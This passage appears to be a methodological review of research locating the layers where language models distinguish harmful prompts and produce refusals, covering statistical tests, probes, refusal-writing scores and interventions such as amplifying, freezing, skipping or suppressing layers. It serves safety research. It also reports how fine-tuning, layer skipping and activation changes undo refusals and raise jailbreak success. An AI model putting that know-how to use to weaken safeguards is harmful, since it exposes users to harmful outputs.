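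If each layer has a 5% chance of a false positive and the layers are independent, a 32-layer model with no real difference at any layer has an 81% chance of at least one false positive. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports results for probes of medical answers with shuffled labels. Their AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to chance, but the best layer exceeded 0.6 in two of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. A rule that placed the onset at the first layer with an AUROC above 0.6 would have found an onset in those two cases, even though the labels were meaningless.

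The maximum statistic corrects for this. After each shuffle, the researcher keeps only the highest score from any layer, and the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold for every layer. If some layers are noisier than others, the researcher should first put the scores on a common scale, or the noisiest layers will set the threshold for all of them. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, describes a shuffling test of this kind, although its final test uses a single quantity chosen in advance.

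Neuroscientists face much the same problem when they estimate how soon after a stimulus a brain signal appears, except that they choose a time point instead of a layer. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, explains that the maximum statistic controls errors well enough to support claims about individual time points, but misses weaker effects.

### Requiring the difference to last

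Requiring the separation to persist across neighbouring layers guards against isolated spikes. The simplest version is the sustained-gap rule, but its length and threshold are arbitrary. A cluster test replaces the fixed length with a comparison against chance. It groups neighbouring points that pass an initial threshold, then checks whether the group is larger than the largest groups in shuffled data. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* uses this test with 1,000 random relabellings. For language models, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) ran a related test across layers in a study of word errors and found the same group of deep layers in held-out data.

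Such a test must use the same shuffled labels at every layer so that the null data preserve the dependence between layers. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a chance difference at layer 5 will often still be there at layer 6, so high scores at three consecutive layers are not independent confirmations.

A significant cluster doesn't establish where the effect begins. Rousselet points out that the p-value belongs to the cluster as a whole, so the cluster's first point may be noise next to a real effect. He defines an onset as a sustained absence of an effect followed by its sustained presence, and the usual tests don't examine that change directly. A non-significant result at layer 5 also doesn't show that there is no difference there.

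The number of prompts can change the layer at which a study places the onset, particularly when the difference between harmful and benign prompts grows gradually. Suppose the difference is 0.02 at layer 1 and increases by 0.02 per layer. If a study can detect only differences above 0.10, it will place the onset at layer 6. With four times as many prompts, the detection limit falls to about 0.05 and the onset moves to layer 3 for the same model.

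Change-point methods estimate the transition directly. A simple one splits the curve into two parts at the point where giving each part its own average fits best. In Rousselet's simulations, an algorithm of this family estimated onsets better than the point-by-point tests. On the invented curve, the best single split starts the second part at layer 7, but starting it at layer 3 or 6 fits almost as well because the curve has no sharp onset.

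### An interval for the layer

A bootstrap shows how much the selected layer depends on which prompts were used. The researcher draws a new set of prompts or matched pairs from the original set, allowing repeats, then recomputes the curve and applies the same rule. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the selected layers gives an interval. *How face perception unfolds over time* does this with brain recordings from different people and reports separate intervals for the onset and the first peak. In a study with probes, all copies of a prompt must stay together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe is tested on prompts it was trained on.

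The full distribution is more informative than the interval alone. With a threshold of 0.09, the invented curve has a borderline score at layer 3, so small changes in the prompts would mostly switch the onset between layers 3 and 7. An interval from 3 to 7 would make layer 5 look plausible, though the onset would hardly ever fall there.

Some work on harmful prompts uses a bootstrap for quantities other than the chosen layer. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) resamples 16 prompt pairs 1,000 times to see how stable its measure of separation is. For harmful content in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the original estimate was 8.37 standard deviations, which is above the 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The paper attributes this to choosing the direction that best separates that sample. Mohammad and Bayazıt bootstrap differences in F1 but not the onset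 layer. In *TraceRouter*, Shi and colleagues don't report how often the first peak moves when the prompts change.

*DANGERLENS* (2026) averages its measure over a fixed band from 45% to 90% of the model's depth, roughly layers 15 to 28 of 32, instead of selecting a layer from the results. It uses 5,000 bootstrap draws to estimate the uncertainty. The fixed band prevents a single layer that scores well by chance from determining the result, but an average over the band can't show where separation begins.

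## Which module separates the prompts, and whether safety training creates the separation

Each point on a hidden-state curve combines the output of two kinds of module, attention and the MLP. Weng and colleagues measured the two separately. They also compared models before and after safety training. This comparison is relevant to a dispute about whether safety training creates the separation between harmful and benign prompts or only uses one that already exists.

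Weng and colleagues used 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, which has only been pretrained on a large body of text, and the instruct model its developer made from it with further training. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which matches each of 100 harmful requests with a benign one of similar sentence structure. They trained their probes on 70 of these prompt pairs and tested them on the other 30.

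### Recognition and refusal as separate quantities

Two of their four measures concern recognition. One is the AUROC of a probe that sees only a module's update, the vector that the module adds to the residual stream. The other is the separability gain:

gain = AUROC of the hidden state after the update − AUROC of the hidden state before it

A module's update can separate harmful from benign prompts by itself without improving the separation in the hidden state. Suppose a probe on the hidden state just before the MLP has an AUROC of 0.88. A probe on the MLP's update alone might reach 0.85, but if the update only repeats information already in the hidden state, the AUROC after adding it is still 0.88 and the gain is zero.

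The remaining measures concern refusal. The refusal evidence score, RES, converts a hidden state h into vocabulary scores and compares two lists of eight words:

RES(h) = log Σ exp(score of each refusal word) − log Σ exp(score of each compliance word)

The refusal list includes "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance list includes "Sure" and "Here". After the last layer, RES is the logarithm of a ratio, the total probability of the refusal words divided by that of the compliance words. The refusal writing score, RWS, is the change that a module makes to it:

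RWS = RES after the update − RES before the update

Suppose RES uses only those four words, with "Sorry" and "cannot" scoring 2 and 1, and "Sure" and "Here" scoring 3 and 1. RES is then −0.81, which favours complying. If an MLP raises "Sorry" to 4, RES becomes 0.92, so the MLP has a writing score of about 1.7. A module could raise RES on every prompt, harmful or not, so Weng and colleagues subtract the average writing score on benign prompts from the average on harmful ones. If the same MLP adds 0.2 on benign prompts, its harm-selective writing is about 1.5.

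### Attention early, MLPs late

Averaged over layers, attention updates had a higher AUROC than MLP updates in all 36 models, and the difference was largest in the early layers. Adding the attention updates to the hidden states made harmful and benign prompts easier to separate, mostly in early layers, while adding the MLP updates left them about as easy to separate or slightly harder.

In the instruct models, attention had to separate the prompts first, because Weng and colleagues read activations at the last token of the chat template, and differences between prompts reach that token only through attention. The MLP result is more informative, because MLPs are nonlinear and could have made the difference easier for a linear probe to find, but they did not.

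The result is also about what attention modules add to the residual stream, so it doesn't support using attention weights to find the onset layer.

MLPs matter more than attention for refusal. The MLPs' harm-selective writing, summed over layers, was higher in the instruct model than in the base model in all 18 pairs, while attention's was higher in 12. The MLP total exceeded the attention total in every instruct model.

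The writing scores of all the modules add up exactly to the change in RES from the first layer's input to the last layer's output. The last template token starts with the same vector in every prompt, so in an instruct model the harm-selective scores must add up to the final difference in RES between harmful and benign prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the MLPs contributed 12.32 and attention −0.05, for a final difference of 12.27. Any model that begins its replies to harmful requests with "Sorry" and to benign ones with "Sure" will have a large total, so the increase itself is less informative than it may seem. The scores add information about how the total divides between modules and layers.

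That division depends little on the choice of words. Weng and colleagues tested three models with their own lists and three alternatives, two of them built from each model's actual replies. The MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list. To check whether the MLPs of instruct models have larger effects on every word, they also compared the refusal lists with random word lists of the same size. The MLPs' positive writing was 1.10 times the typical value for the random lists in base models and 4.20 times in instruct models.

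But all these lists could miss important earlier layers, because RES scores every layer using the vocabulary matrix that the model applies after its last layer. If a middle layer represents the coming refusal in a form that this matrix can't translate, its score will be close to zero, and RES will attribute the signal to a later MLP that only converts it into words.

### Where the late concentration comes from

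The share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the network rose from a median of 23.01% in base models to 63.86% in instruct models. An even spread over the layers would put about 25% there. Weng and colleagues conclude that post-training, which turns a base model into an instruct model, concentrates refusal writing in late layers.

But the instruct models received the prompts in their chat templates, while the base models received the bare prompts. In a control experiment with six pairs, Weng and colleagues gave both models identical plain text ending in "Assistant response:" and took their measurements at the final colon.

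| Pair | Total MLP writing, base → instruct | Share in last quarter, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

The total still rose in every pair, but the late share rose in only two. The median late share went from 29% to 33%, a small change compared with the one in the main comparison. The late concentration therefore seems to depend heavily on the chat template and the position it creates, as well as on any change in the weights. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that Llama-3-Instruct-8B refuses far fewer harmful instructions without its template tokens.

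### Timing during reasoning

In reasoning models, a signal can be located by the point in the text where it appears as well as by its layer. Weng and colleagues examined six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at six positions: the start of the assistant's turn, the start of the reasoning, three points within the reasoning, and just before the first word of the answer.

Probes could distinguish harmful from benign prompts at all six positions. Their AUROC fell once the reasoning was under way and recovered just before the answer. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. The MLP total for refusal writing, by contrast, stayed low at all three points within the reasoning and then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that position was 13.94, so the jump does not require reasoning text.

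Weng and colleagues say the model continues to recognise harm but delays refusal. That may be right, but RES measures support for certain words as the next word. Partway through a sentence of reasoning, "Sorry" is an unlikely next word even if the model has already written that it should decline. A low score there shows that the model is not about to begin a refusal, but it may still have made progress towards one.

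The recognition result also needs caution because, by the middle of its reasoning, a model may have written that the request is illegal. A probe at that position can pick up that comment as well as the user's prompt.

### No gap in base models, but high probe accuracy

Li and colleagues found the angle gap in four chat models but not in the base versions of three of them (the fourth, Phi-3, had no released base version). They concluded that base models cannot tell harmful questions from benign ones and that the safety layers result directly from safety training.

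Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They trained two simple classifiers, a linear support vector machine and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, on the last token's hidden state at every layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers did little better than guessing on the input vectors, but their accuracy exceeded 95% after a few layers and was about equally high in base and chat models. Zhou and colleagues argue that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, and that safety training connects these concepts to refusal.

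Their second claim has separate support. When they converted the middle-layer activations of Llama-2-7b-chat into vocabulary words, malicious prompts produced words typical of refusals and normal prompts produced welcoming ones, starting around layer 16. Base models showed neither pattern. Across seven chat models, those that produced more consistent middle-layer words for malicious prompts were also harder to jailbreak, with a correlation of −0.81. Seven models is a small sample, but the result agrees with the growth in refusal writing that Weng and colleagues measured.

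The evidence for ethical concepts is weaker because the malicious prompts came from three published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their classifiers could also tell the GPT-4 prompts from the Claude prompts, which were all harmless and on similar topics. The classifiers did so with about 95% accuracy, averaged over layers. Claude's prompts were longer, at 13.9 tokens on average compared with 9.8, but Zhou and colleagues could not establish whether length was the reason. An accuracy of 95% on malicious and normal prompts is therefore no higher than the classifiers achieved on two sets of harmless prompts.

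The same objection applies to their result for jailbreaks. By layer 5 (counting from 0), the classifiers sorted jailbreak, malicious and normal prompts into three groups with at least 97% accuracy in every chat model tested. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers still register the harmfulness of jailbreak prompts. But two of the three attack methods wrap the request in a long scenario and the third appends an optimised string, so the classifiers could be recognising those formats rather than harmfulness.

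### How one model can produce both results

The two findings are compatible because they come from different methods of measurement. In the earlier three-number example, enlarging the harm component made a barely detectable angle gap clear, while a probe separated the prompts perfectly before and after the change. If safety training enlarges the component in the same way and changes nothing else, a researcher who measures angles would conclude that it created the separation, while one who trains probes would conclude that it had no effect.

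Zhou and colleagues also plotted real hidden states with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while keeping near neighbours close together. For most chat models, the malicious and normal prompts formed clearly separate areas after eight or nine layers. For base models, the map did not separate them well, even though the classifiers did. Like the angle gap, t-SNE responds mainly to large differences, and it also made safety training appear to create the separation.

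Refusal training is another reason the angle gap might appear only in chat models. Li and colleagues measured the gap at the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group mainly by whether the model goes on to refuse. A base model isn't trained to refuse, so it would lack the part of the gap due to refusal, regardless of what it encodes about harm.

Both arguments show only that a missing angle gap is poor evidence against base models encoding harm, not that base models do encode it. Weng and colleagues offer better evidence than the 2024 classifiers because they used harmful and benign prompts with similar sentence structures. They could already decode harmfulness in the base models, and the average AUROC did not systematically rise after post-training for either module. Attention's lead over the MLPs widened, but mainly because harmfulness became harder to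 decode from the MLP updates.

That comparison also has weaknesses. Weng and colleagues read each base model at the final token of the bare prompt, which may be one of the user's own words, so two prompts can already differ there in the input to the first layer. With only 30 harmful and 30 benign prompts in the test set, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, so modest gains at single layers would be hard to detect. The prompts are similar in structure but may differ in vocabulary, so a probe might succeed by detecting words such as "bomb". A shuffled-label control would not expose this, because those words do occur more often in harmful prompts.

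### What an untrained network can separate

An untrained network is a better control for vocabulary because it can't have learned anything about harm. Maruyama and Pace could use one because the developer of Olmo 3 7B has released checkpoints from throughout the model's training. They examined 39 of them, from the start of pretraining to the final instruct model. Their report is an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, whose automated filter rejected it, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed paper, but its controls are unusually useful here.

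At each checkpoint they computed a harm direction at layer 15, which runs from the average harmless state to the average harmful one. The harmful prompts covered seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. The AUROC was already above 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including those near initialisation, although they had expected it to rise during training. A model that has learned little or nothing can therefore still produce a high AUROC when the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections.

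They then changed the test prompts in three ways:

- Another language model rewrote them with different vocabulary but the same meaning. The AUROC at early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, then gradually recovered during training.
- They took harmful prompts from two other collections and paired them with benign versions that replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure. The untrained model now scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and the AUROC rose more steadily as training went on.
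- They used paraphrases of those benign versions, which no longer matched the harmful prompts in structure. High early scores returned.

The matched test is the strongest evidence here that pretraining builds a distinction between harmful and benign content, because scores on it start near chance and improve before any safety training. A study can easily lose this control, since paraphrasing the benign prompts to change only their style brought back the misleading early scores.

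Safety training still changed the directions. They were similar between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints but shifted markedly between the base model and the first round of supervised fine-tuning. The shift looked much the same for every category of harm, so Maruyama and Pace interpret it as a reorganisation of the whole representation rather than of harmfulness specifically. Directions taken about 80,000 steps into pretraining could already separate harmful from benign prompts in the final models, but only on the easier test, where vocabulary helps distinguish them.

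Maruyama and Pace added these directions to the instruct model's hidden states. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced incoherent text, those from later in pretraining changed the refusal rate modestly, and those from after post-training changed it much more. Maruyama and Pace had chosen layer 15 because it worked best in the finished instruct model, which may favour the later checkpoints. Because they used only one layer, they couldn't determine whether the onset layer moves during training.

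### What safety training adds

If pretraining supplies the information and safety training attaches refusal to it, then removing the refusal should not remove the information. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three instruct models for code generation on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with most harmful requests, but new probes trained on their late layers after fine-tuning still had an AUROC above 0.97. The information therefore survived, though not necessarily in its original form.

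Safety training therefore enlarges an existing separation, relative to everything else in the hidden state, rather than creating one from nothing. It also gives the separation much more influence on the reply. *HARC* (2026) adds that harmfulness and refusal remain distinct after this training. In Llama-3.1-8B, their directions diverge most in the late layers, where a researcher who tracks refusal would be measuring something other than harmfulness.

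Safety training may change how models represent harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights from models and compared the drop in harmful output with the loss of general usefulness. It also disabled refusal, so that models could not seem safer just by declining to answer. Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with full safety training still produced far fewer harmful responses after the weights were removed. Mistral-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, either kept producing them or became much less useful. The paper concludes that safety training restructures how models encode harmfulness. However, its evidence is about how models generate harmful text, which safety training might change without changing how they process prompts.

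An onset layer found from the angle gap in a chat model may therefore result from safety training, while one found with a probe in the same model may result from pretraining. A direct test would locate the onset in a base model and its instruct version, using the same matched prompts, template and token position. Weng and colleagues' control experiment has this design, but they used it to measure refusal writing rather than the AUROC of their probes.

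## Testing whether the layer matters

A curve over depth shows only a correlation between a layer's internal vectors and the labels on the prompts. To find out whether the layer contributes to the model's reply, a researcher has to change something inside it, leave the rest of the model as it is, and see whether the reply changes.

In the poisoning example, suppose a researcher removes the difference between "guests" and "rats" from the last token's hidden state at layer 9. If the model now answers the question about the guests, its refusal depended on that difference. If it still refuses, layer 9 may matter anyway, because the hidden states of the user's words still differ and attention in layer 10 can carry the same information to the last token again.

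A changed reply may not mean that the layer matters, because almost any large disturbance affects what a model writes. These experiments need a control in which the researcher makes a change of similar size somewhere else.

### Amplifying a range of layers

Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant slightly above 1 increases what the layer adds to the residual stream, and so its influence on the reply, while a constant below 1 reduces both. Li and colleagues used this scaling to decide where their safety layers begin and end.

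Multiplying every matrix in a layer by 1.2 increases the attention output by a factor of about 1.2² = 1.44, because the information that an attention head moves passes through two weight matrices. The MLPs in Llama models combine three matrices, so their output grows by a factor of roughly 1.2³ = 1.73. When Li and colleagues multiplied the weights in layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.5, the model answered "How to kill time?" by endlessly repeating a sentence about making a smile. With a constant of 1.05, the results hardly differed between ranges of layers, so the researchers moved the constant away from 1 in steps of 0.05 until the differences became clear.

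They also needed a sensitive measure. Malicious questions did not work well, because amplifying layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and amplifying layers 7 to 12 both left nine questions that the model was inclined to answer. So they counted refusals of the 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions instead. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of them before any change. With the constant at 1.15, the counts were as follows:

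| Moving the upper edge | Refusals | Moving the lower edge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 9–12 | 187 | Layers 8–14 | 263 |
| Layers 9–13 | 227 | Layers 7–14 | 268 |
| Layers 9–14 | 237 | Layers 6–14 | 297 |
| Layers 9–15 | 218 | Layers 5–14 | 189 |
| Layers 9–16 | 219 | Layers 4–14 | 202 |

Li and colleagues first kept the lower edge at layer 9 and moved the upper edge. The count peaked with the upper edge at layer 14. They then fixed the upper edge there and moved the lower edge, and the count peaked at layer 6. These are ten of the 528 ranges possible in a 32-layer model. The table doesn't show whether an upper edge of 13 or 15 would do better once the lower edge is at 6.

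Adding layer 5 to the amplified range lowers the number of refusals from 297 to 189. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to dilution, in which a layer that contributes little to safety reduces the relative weight of those that contribute more. Some dilution is possible, since a larger residual stream makes every other layer's contribution relatively smaller. But adding layer 5 removes 108 of the 128 extra refusals, even though layers 6 to 14 are amplified as strongly as before. More likely, amplifying layer 5 disturbs the input to the later layers. Layer 5 would then matter a great deal to refusal, and the procedure would exclude it only because amplifying it lowers the count. The lower edge of the range is therefore a poor estimate of the first layer involved.

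The most convincing scaling result comes from Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. When Li and colleagues enlarged the weights in layers 11 to 15, refusals rose from 270 to 368, and when they shrank them instead, refusals fell to 149. These were the largest rise and fall among the ranges tested. General damage to the model would be unlikely to move the count in opposite directions.

Even so, the count measures how readily the model refuses harmless questions. If amplifying a range of layers made the model refuse everything, that range would get the highest possible count, and the search includes no ordinary questions that would expose this. A peak in the count shows which layers promote refusal when amplified, but these may not be the layers that distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

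### Freezing the same layers during fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because it uses malicious questions. Across the four chat models, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data raised the share of malicious questions answered by 25.5 percentage points on average. Freezing the safety layers reduced the rise to 3.5 points. When the training answers all began with "Sure, the answer is:", the share rose by 58.0 points without freezing and 2.8 points with it.

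Li and colleagues also froze other parts of the models as a control. These are the shares of malicious questions that two of the models answered after fine-tuning on harmless data:

| Layers frozen | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.42% | 10.58% |
| Safety layers | 9.62% | 2.88% |
| All layers before them | 59.42% | 33.65% |
| All layers after them | 37.31% | 13.65% |

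In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing the 19 layers after the safety layers gave far less protection than freezing the seven safety layers, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training fewer layers. Freezing the six earliest layers was worse than freezing nothing. This is good evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusal largely by changing weights in the middle of these models.

The freezing result is weaker evidence that harmful intent first appears in the safety layers. Freezing only part of the range also helped, though less than freezing all of it, so the effect does not depend on one layer. Freezing did not preserve refusal when the training data contained enough malicious examples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 normal examples and 200 malicious ones, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 68.3% of malicious questions with its safety layers frozen, compared with 93.5% without freezing. Since the frozen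 weights had not changed, changes elsewhere were enough to undo most refusals, either by altering the input to the safety layers or what later layers did with their output.

### Suppressing a pathway traced from the onset layer

Shi and colleagues change activations instead of weights, starting at the onset layer they found with the attention-divergence score. They score each sparse autoencoder feature at that layer by multiplying how often it is active by its average strength, then subtract its score on benign prompts from its score on harmful ones. They translate the features with the largest differences back into the layer's neurons (the entries in its vectors) and use the neurons with the largest values as the sources.

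They then set the sources to zero and measure the effect on every neuron in the later layers. The feature influence score, FIS, of a later neuron is

FIS = f · μ · Δ

where f is how often the neuron's activation is positive, μ is its average when positive, and Δ is the average absolute change after the sources go to zero. If a neuron is positive half the time, averages 0.8 when positive and changes by 0.5, its score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The first two factors multiply to the average of the positive part of the activation, so a neuron that is always negative scores zero however much it changes. The traced pathway can therefore miss neurons that respond strongly to the sources.

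The neurons with high scores form the pathway. In each later layer, the defence changes their activations and leaves the others alone:

new activations = (1 − λ) · (pathway neurons) + (all other neurons)

Shi and colleagues describe this as severing the pathway, which is accurate only when λ is 1. At their preferred setting, λ = 2, the factor is −1, so an activation of 0.8 becomes −0.8. This reverses the pathway's contribution instead of removing it. They tested several values on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the nudity prompts from I2P:

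| λ | Pathway activations | Defence success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 82.2% |
| 1 | Removed | 92.8% |
| 2 | Reversed | 99.2% |
| 3 | Reversed and doubled | 99.7% |

Removing the pathway cut failures from 17.8% of prompts to 7.2%, which is direct evidence that it contributes to prohibited images. Reversing it cut failures to 0.8%, but the extra gain is weaker evidence of how the model normally works, since it may come from pushing the model away from nudity with activations that the prompt would not have produced. A setting of 3 added little safety and noticeably weakened the match between image and caption.

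Two further experiments on the same model and prompts test whether this pathway is special. Amplifying it by a factor chosen to match the suppression's strength lowered the defence success rate from 82.2% to 72.2%. Suppressing randomly chosen paths of similar strength lowered the rate to 68.7%.

Shi and colleagues take the amplification result as proof that the pathway acts as a switch for harmful content, but their random control weakens that argument, because disturbing random paths made the model even less safe. They would need to amplify random paths too to show that the drop to 72.2% depends on this particular pathway. The suppression result is much stronger evidence. Suppressing the traced paths nearly eliminated failures, while suppressing random ones made them more common, so a general loss of activity can't explain the improvement. The image generators FLUX.1 Dev and Show-o2 also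 failed less often after suppression and more often after amplification.

Another comparison counts against the claim that the onset layer is a bottleneck. Shi and colleagues found that suppressing only the source neurons worked less well than also changing the pathway further on, in image generators, language models and language models that accept images. If all the harmful information had to pass through those neurons, blocking them should have been enough. Some of it must reach later layers by other routes, either through different neurons in the onset layer or as information that the sparse autoencoder did not isolate.

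The amplification and random controls in *TraceRouter* also come only from image generators. For language models, the paper mainly reports how often jailbreaks fail. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this rate rose from 63.2% to 99.6% on average over five attacks. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 0.8 points, but such a test includes few questions that a cautious model would refuse, so it can't show whether the intervention blocks only harmful requests or also makes the model refuse more harmless ones that sound dangerous.

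### Swapping module outputs between matched prompts

A matched pair of prompts allows a more natural intervention, because the replacement activations come from the model itself. In activation patching, a researcher records some of the model's activations on one prompt and inserts them while the model processes the other. The choice of activations matters, because replacing every token's hidden state would not help find the layer. The rest of the computation would become identical to that for the other prompt, so the next-word prediction would change in the same way whether the replacement came after layer 3, layer 9 or layer 20.

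Weng and colleagues replaced a much smaller part, the update from one attention module or one MLP, only at the token position that predicts the first word of the reply. They inserted the harmful prompt's update into the benign run and vice versa, and measured the change in the final refusal evidence score.

Replacing a single attention update generally moved the score in the expected direction. Across 21 model configurations without reasoning, this effect became more visible in the middle and later layers, even though attention contributed most to separating harmful from benign prompts in the early layers.

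The early updates may still be useful. The swap affects only one token in one layer, so attention in every later layer can collect information about the original request from the user's words. An early swap leaves more layers to do this than a late one, so the method tends to underestimate how much early layers matter.

To reduce this problem, Weng and colleagues replaced attention updates in several layers at once. In a second condition, they made the same replacement but reset the updates of some later MLPs to their values from the unmodified run. If the harmful prompt's attention updates affect refusal through those MLPs, resetting the MLP updates should block the effect.

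Suppose a benign prompt has a refusal evidence score of −3. Replacing the attention updates raises the score to 2, and resetting the MLPs brings it back to −1.5. The reset therefore removed 3.5 of the replacement's total effect of 5, or 70%. The remaining 1.5 must have reached the output through attention or through MLPs that the researchers did not reset.

The experiment used 100 matched pairs in each of seven configurations: four models without reasoning, and three of them again with reasoning. Without reasoning, the reset blocked between 64% and 87% of the replacement's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, excluding one direction in Llama where the replacement had no clear effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, the reset blocked only 19% in one direction and 11% in the other, so the importance of this route varied a lot even between models from the same developer.

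Resetting any later module might weaken an earlier intervention, so Weng and colleagues added two controls. In one, they chose the layers using 50 pairs, then used the other 50 to compare resetting the MLPs with resetting the attention modules in those layers. Resetting the MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the effect across the three models. Resetting attention removed 19% in one model and increased the effect in the other two. This supports the claim that MLPs, and not just any modules at that depth, carry the signal towards refusal.

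The second control is less favourable to the chosen layers. For each model, Weng and colleagues drew one random set of later MLPs of the same size, which could overlap with the chosen set:

| Model | Update inserted from | Blocked by chosen MLPs | Blocked by random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompt | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful prompt | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Benign prompt | 69% | 30% |
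| Gemma4-12B | Harmful prompt | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4-12B | Benign prompt | 87% | 84% |

The chosen layers did better than the random sets every time, but in Gemma4-12B the difference was small. Many later MLPs seem to help turn recognition into refusal, so it's hard to name one layer where this happens. With only one random set per model, it's uncertain how typical these differences are.

The replies changed along with the scores in some models. Gemma4-12B refused 14 of the 100 benign prompts normally, 58 after receiving attention updates from the harmful prompts, and 16 once the later MLPs' original outputs were restored. The same three counts for Qwen3-8B were 11, 39 and 14. Changes in the other direction were smaller, probably because the harmful words were still in the prompt and later attention modules could attend to them. With attention updates from benign prompts, Gemma4-12B complied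 with 22 of the 100 harmful requests, up from 4. The replacement changed almost nothing in Qwen3.5-9B and had little effect on the replies in all three reasoning configurations.

### Running a model with some layers skipped

The experiments in *SafeDepth* start from systems that reduce computation by letting each token skip layers it appears not to need. One of them, FlexiDepth, skips layers only in the second half of a 32-layer Llama model. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, it gave unsafe replies 41.67% of the time, compared with 8.33% for the full Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

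The comparison with FlexiDepth is a useful test of whether recognizing harmful intent is enough for a refusal, because the prompt still passes through the whole first half of the model, where a classifier can already detect that intent. The six cases in which skipping a single layer turned a refusal into compliance are further evidence that a model can have the information it needs to refuse and still give a harmful answer. The comparison is imperfect because FlexiDepth adds trained components to the model, which could also affect its replies.

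When the researchers restored the skipped computation one layer at a time, some layers lowered the rate of unsafe replies and others raised it. Layers can therefore make refusal less likely as well as more likely, which fits the sudden drop at layer 5 in Llama-2-7b-chat. The result also complicates the plan in *Agent Safety From Within* to stop at the layer where a classifier works best. That plan is reasonable for a filter, which only has to flag a prompt, but it would not preserve the model's own refusal, which depends on later layers.

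### The first layer, the most influential and the most useful

Different interventions can identify different layers, even in the same model. Li and colleagues compare their result for Llama-2-7b-chat with that of *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-Specific Editing* (Wei Zhao and others, 2024), which removed layers and measured how much safety the model lost. The two studies found entirely different safety layers. Both could be right, since amplifying a layer tests the effect of increasing its output, while removing it tests whether the model can function without it.

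The first layer at which a probe can separate harmful from benign prompts may not be the layer that most influences refusal. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, attention in layers 6, 7 and 8 brings the same information about harm to the last token, and the MLP in layer 20 turns it into support for refusal. A probe would first succeed at layer 6. Removing the attention output of any one of those three layers would change little, because the other two would still supply the information, but removing the output of the MLP in layer 20 would stop the refusal.

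A defence may work best between layers 6 and 20, for example at layer 12, even if nothing new happens there. At layer 6 the signal might still be mixed with topic information, so that suppressing it would harm ordinary replies. At layer 20 too little of the model might remain for a correction to take effect. The 99.20% that Shi and colleagues report for the first local peak is evidence only about where to intervene.

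Finding the first layer that contributes to refusal takes a different experiment. In the invented model, a researcher would have to remove the attention outputs of layers 6, 7 and 8 together, confirm that the refusal disappears, and then restore layer 6 alone. If the refusal returns, layer 6 is sufficient to supply the information. Restoring layer 7 or layer 8 alone would also bring the refusal back, so the refusal would not depend on any one of the three.

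## Whether the onset layer is stable across prompts, harms and models

TraceRouter uses one onset layer for every prompt a model receives. That makes sense only if the layer stays roughly the same when the harmful prompts, the kind of harm or the benign prompts used for comparison change. Few studies test this directly. Most report how much a score, a direction or a classifier's accuracy changes, and all three can stay steady while the selected layer changes.

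### New prompts of the same kind

Shi and colleagues checked their attention score on five groups of sensitive prompts, each with its own set of contexts. At each of 12 layers, they computed the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the score / average score

The measured value was 0.0285 at layer 1, fell to a low of 0.0232 at layer 3 and rose to 0.0451 at layer 10. The paper concludes that layer 3 is a well-justified onset layer. It doesn't name the model, but 12 layers and an onset at layer 3 match the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

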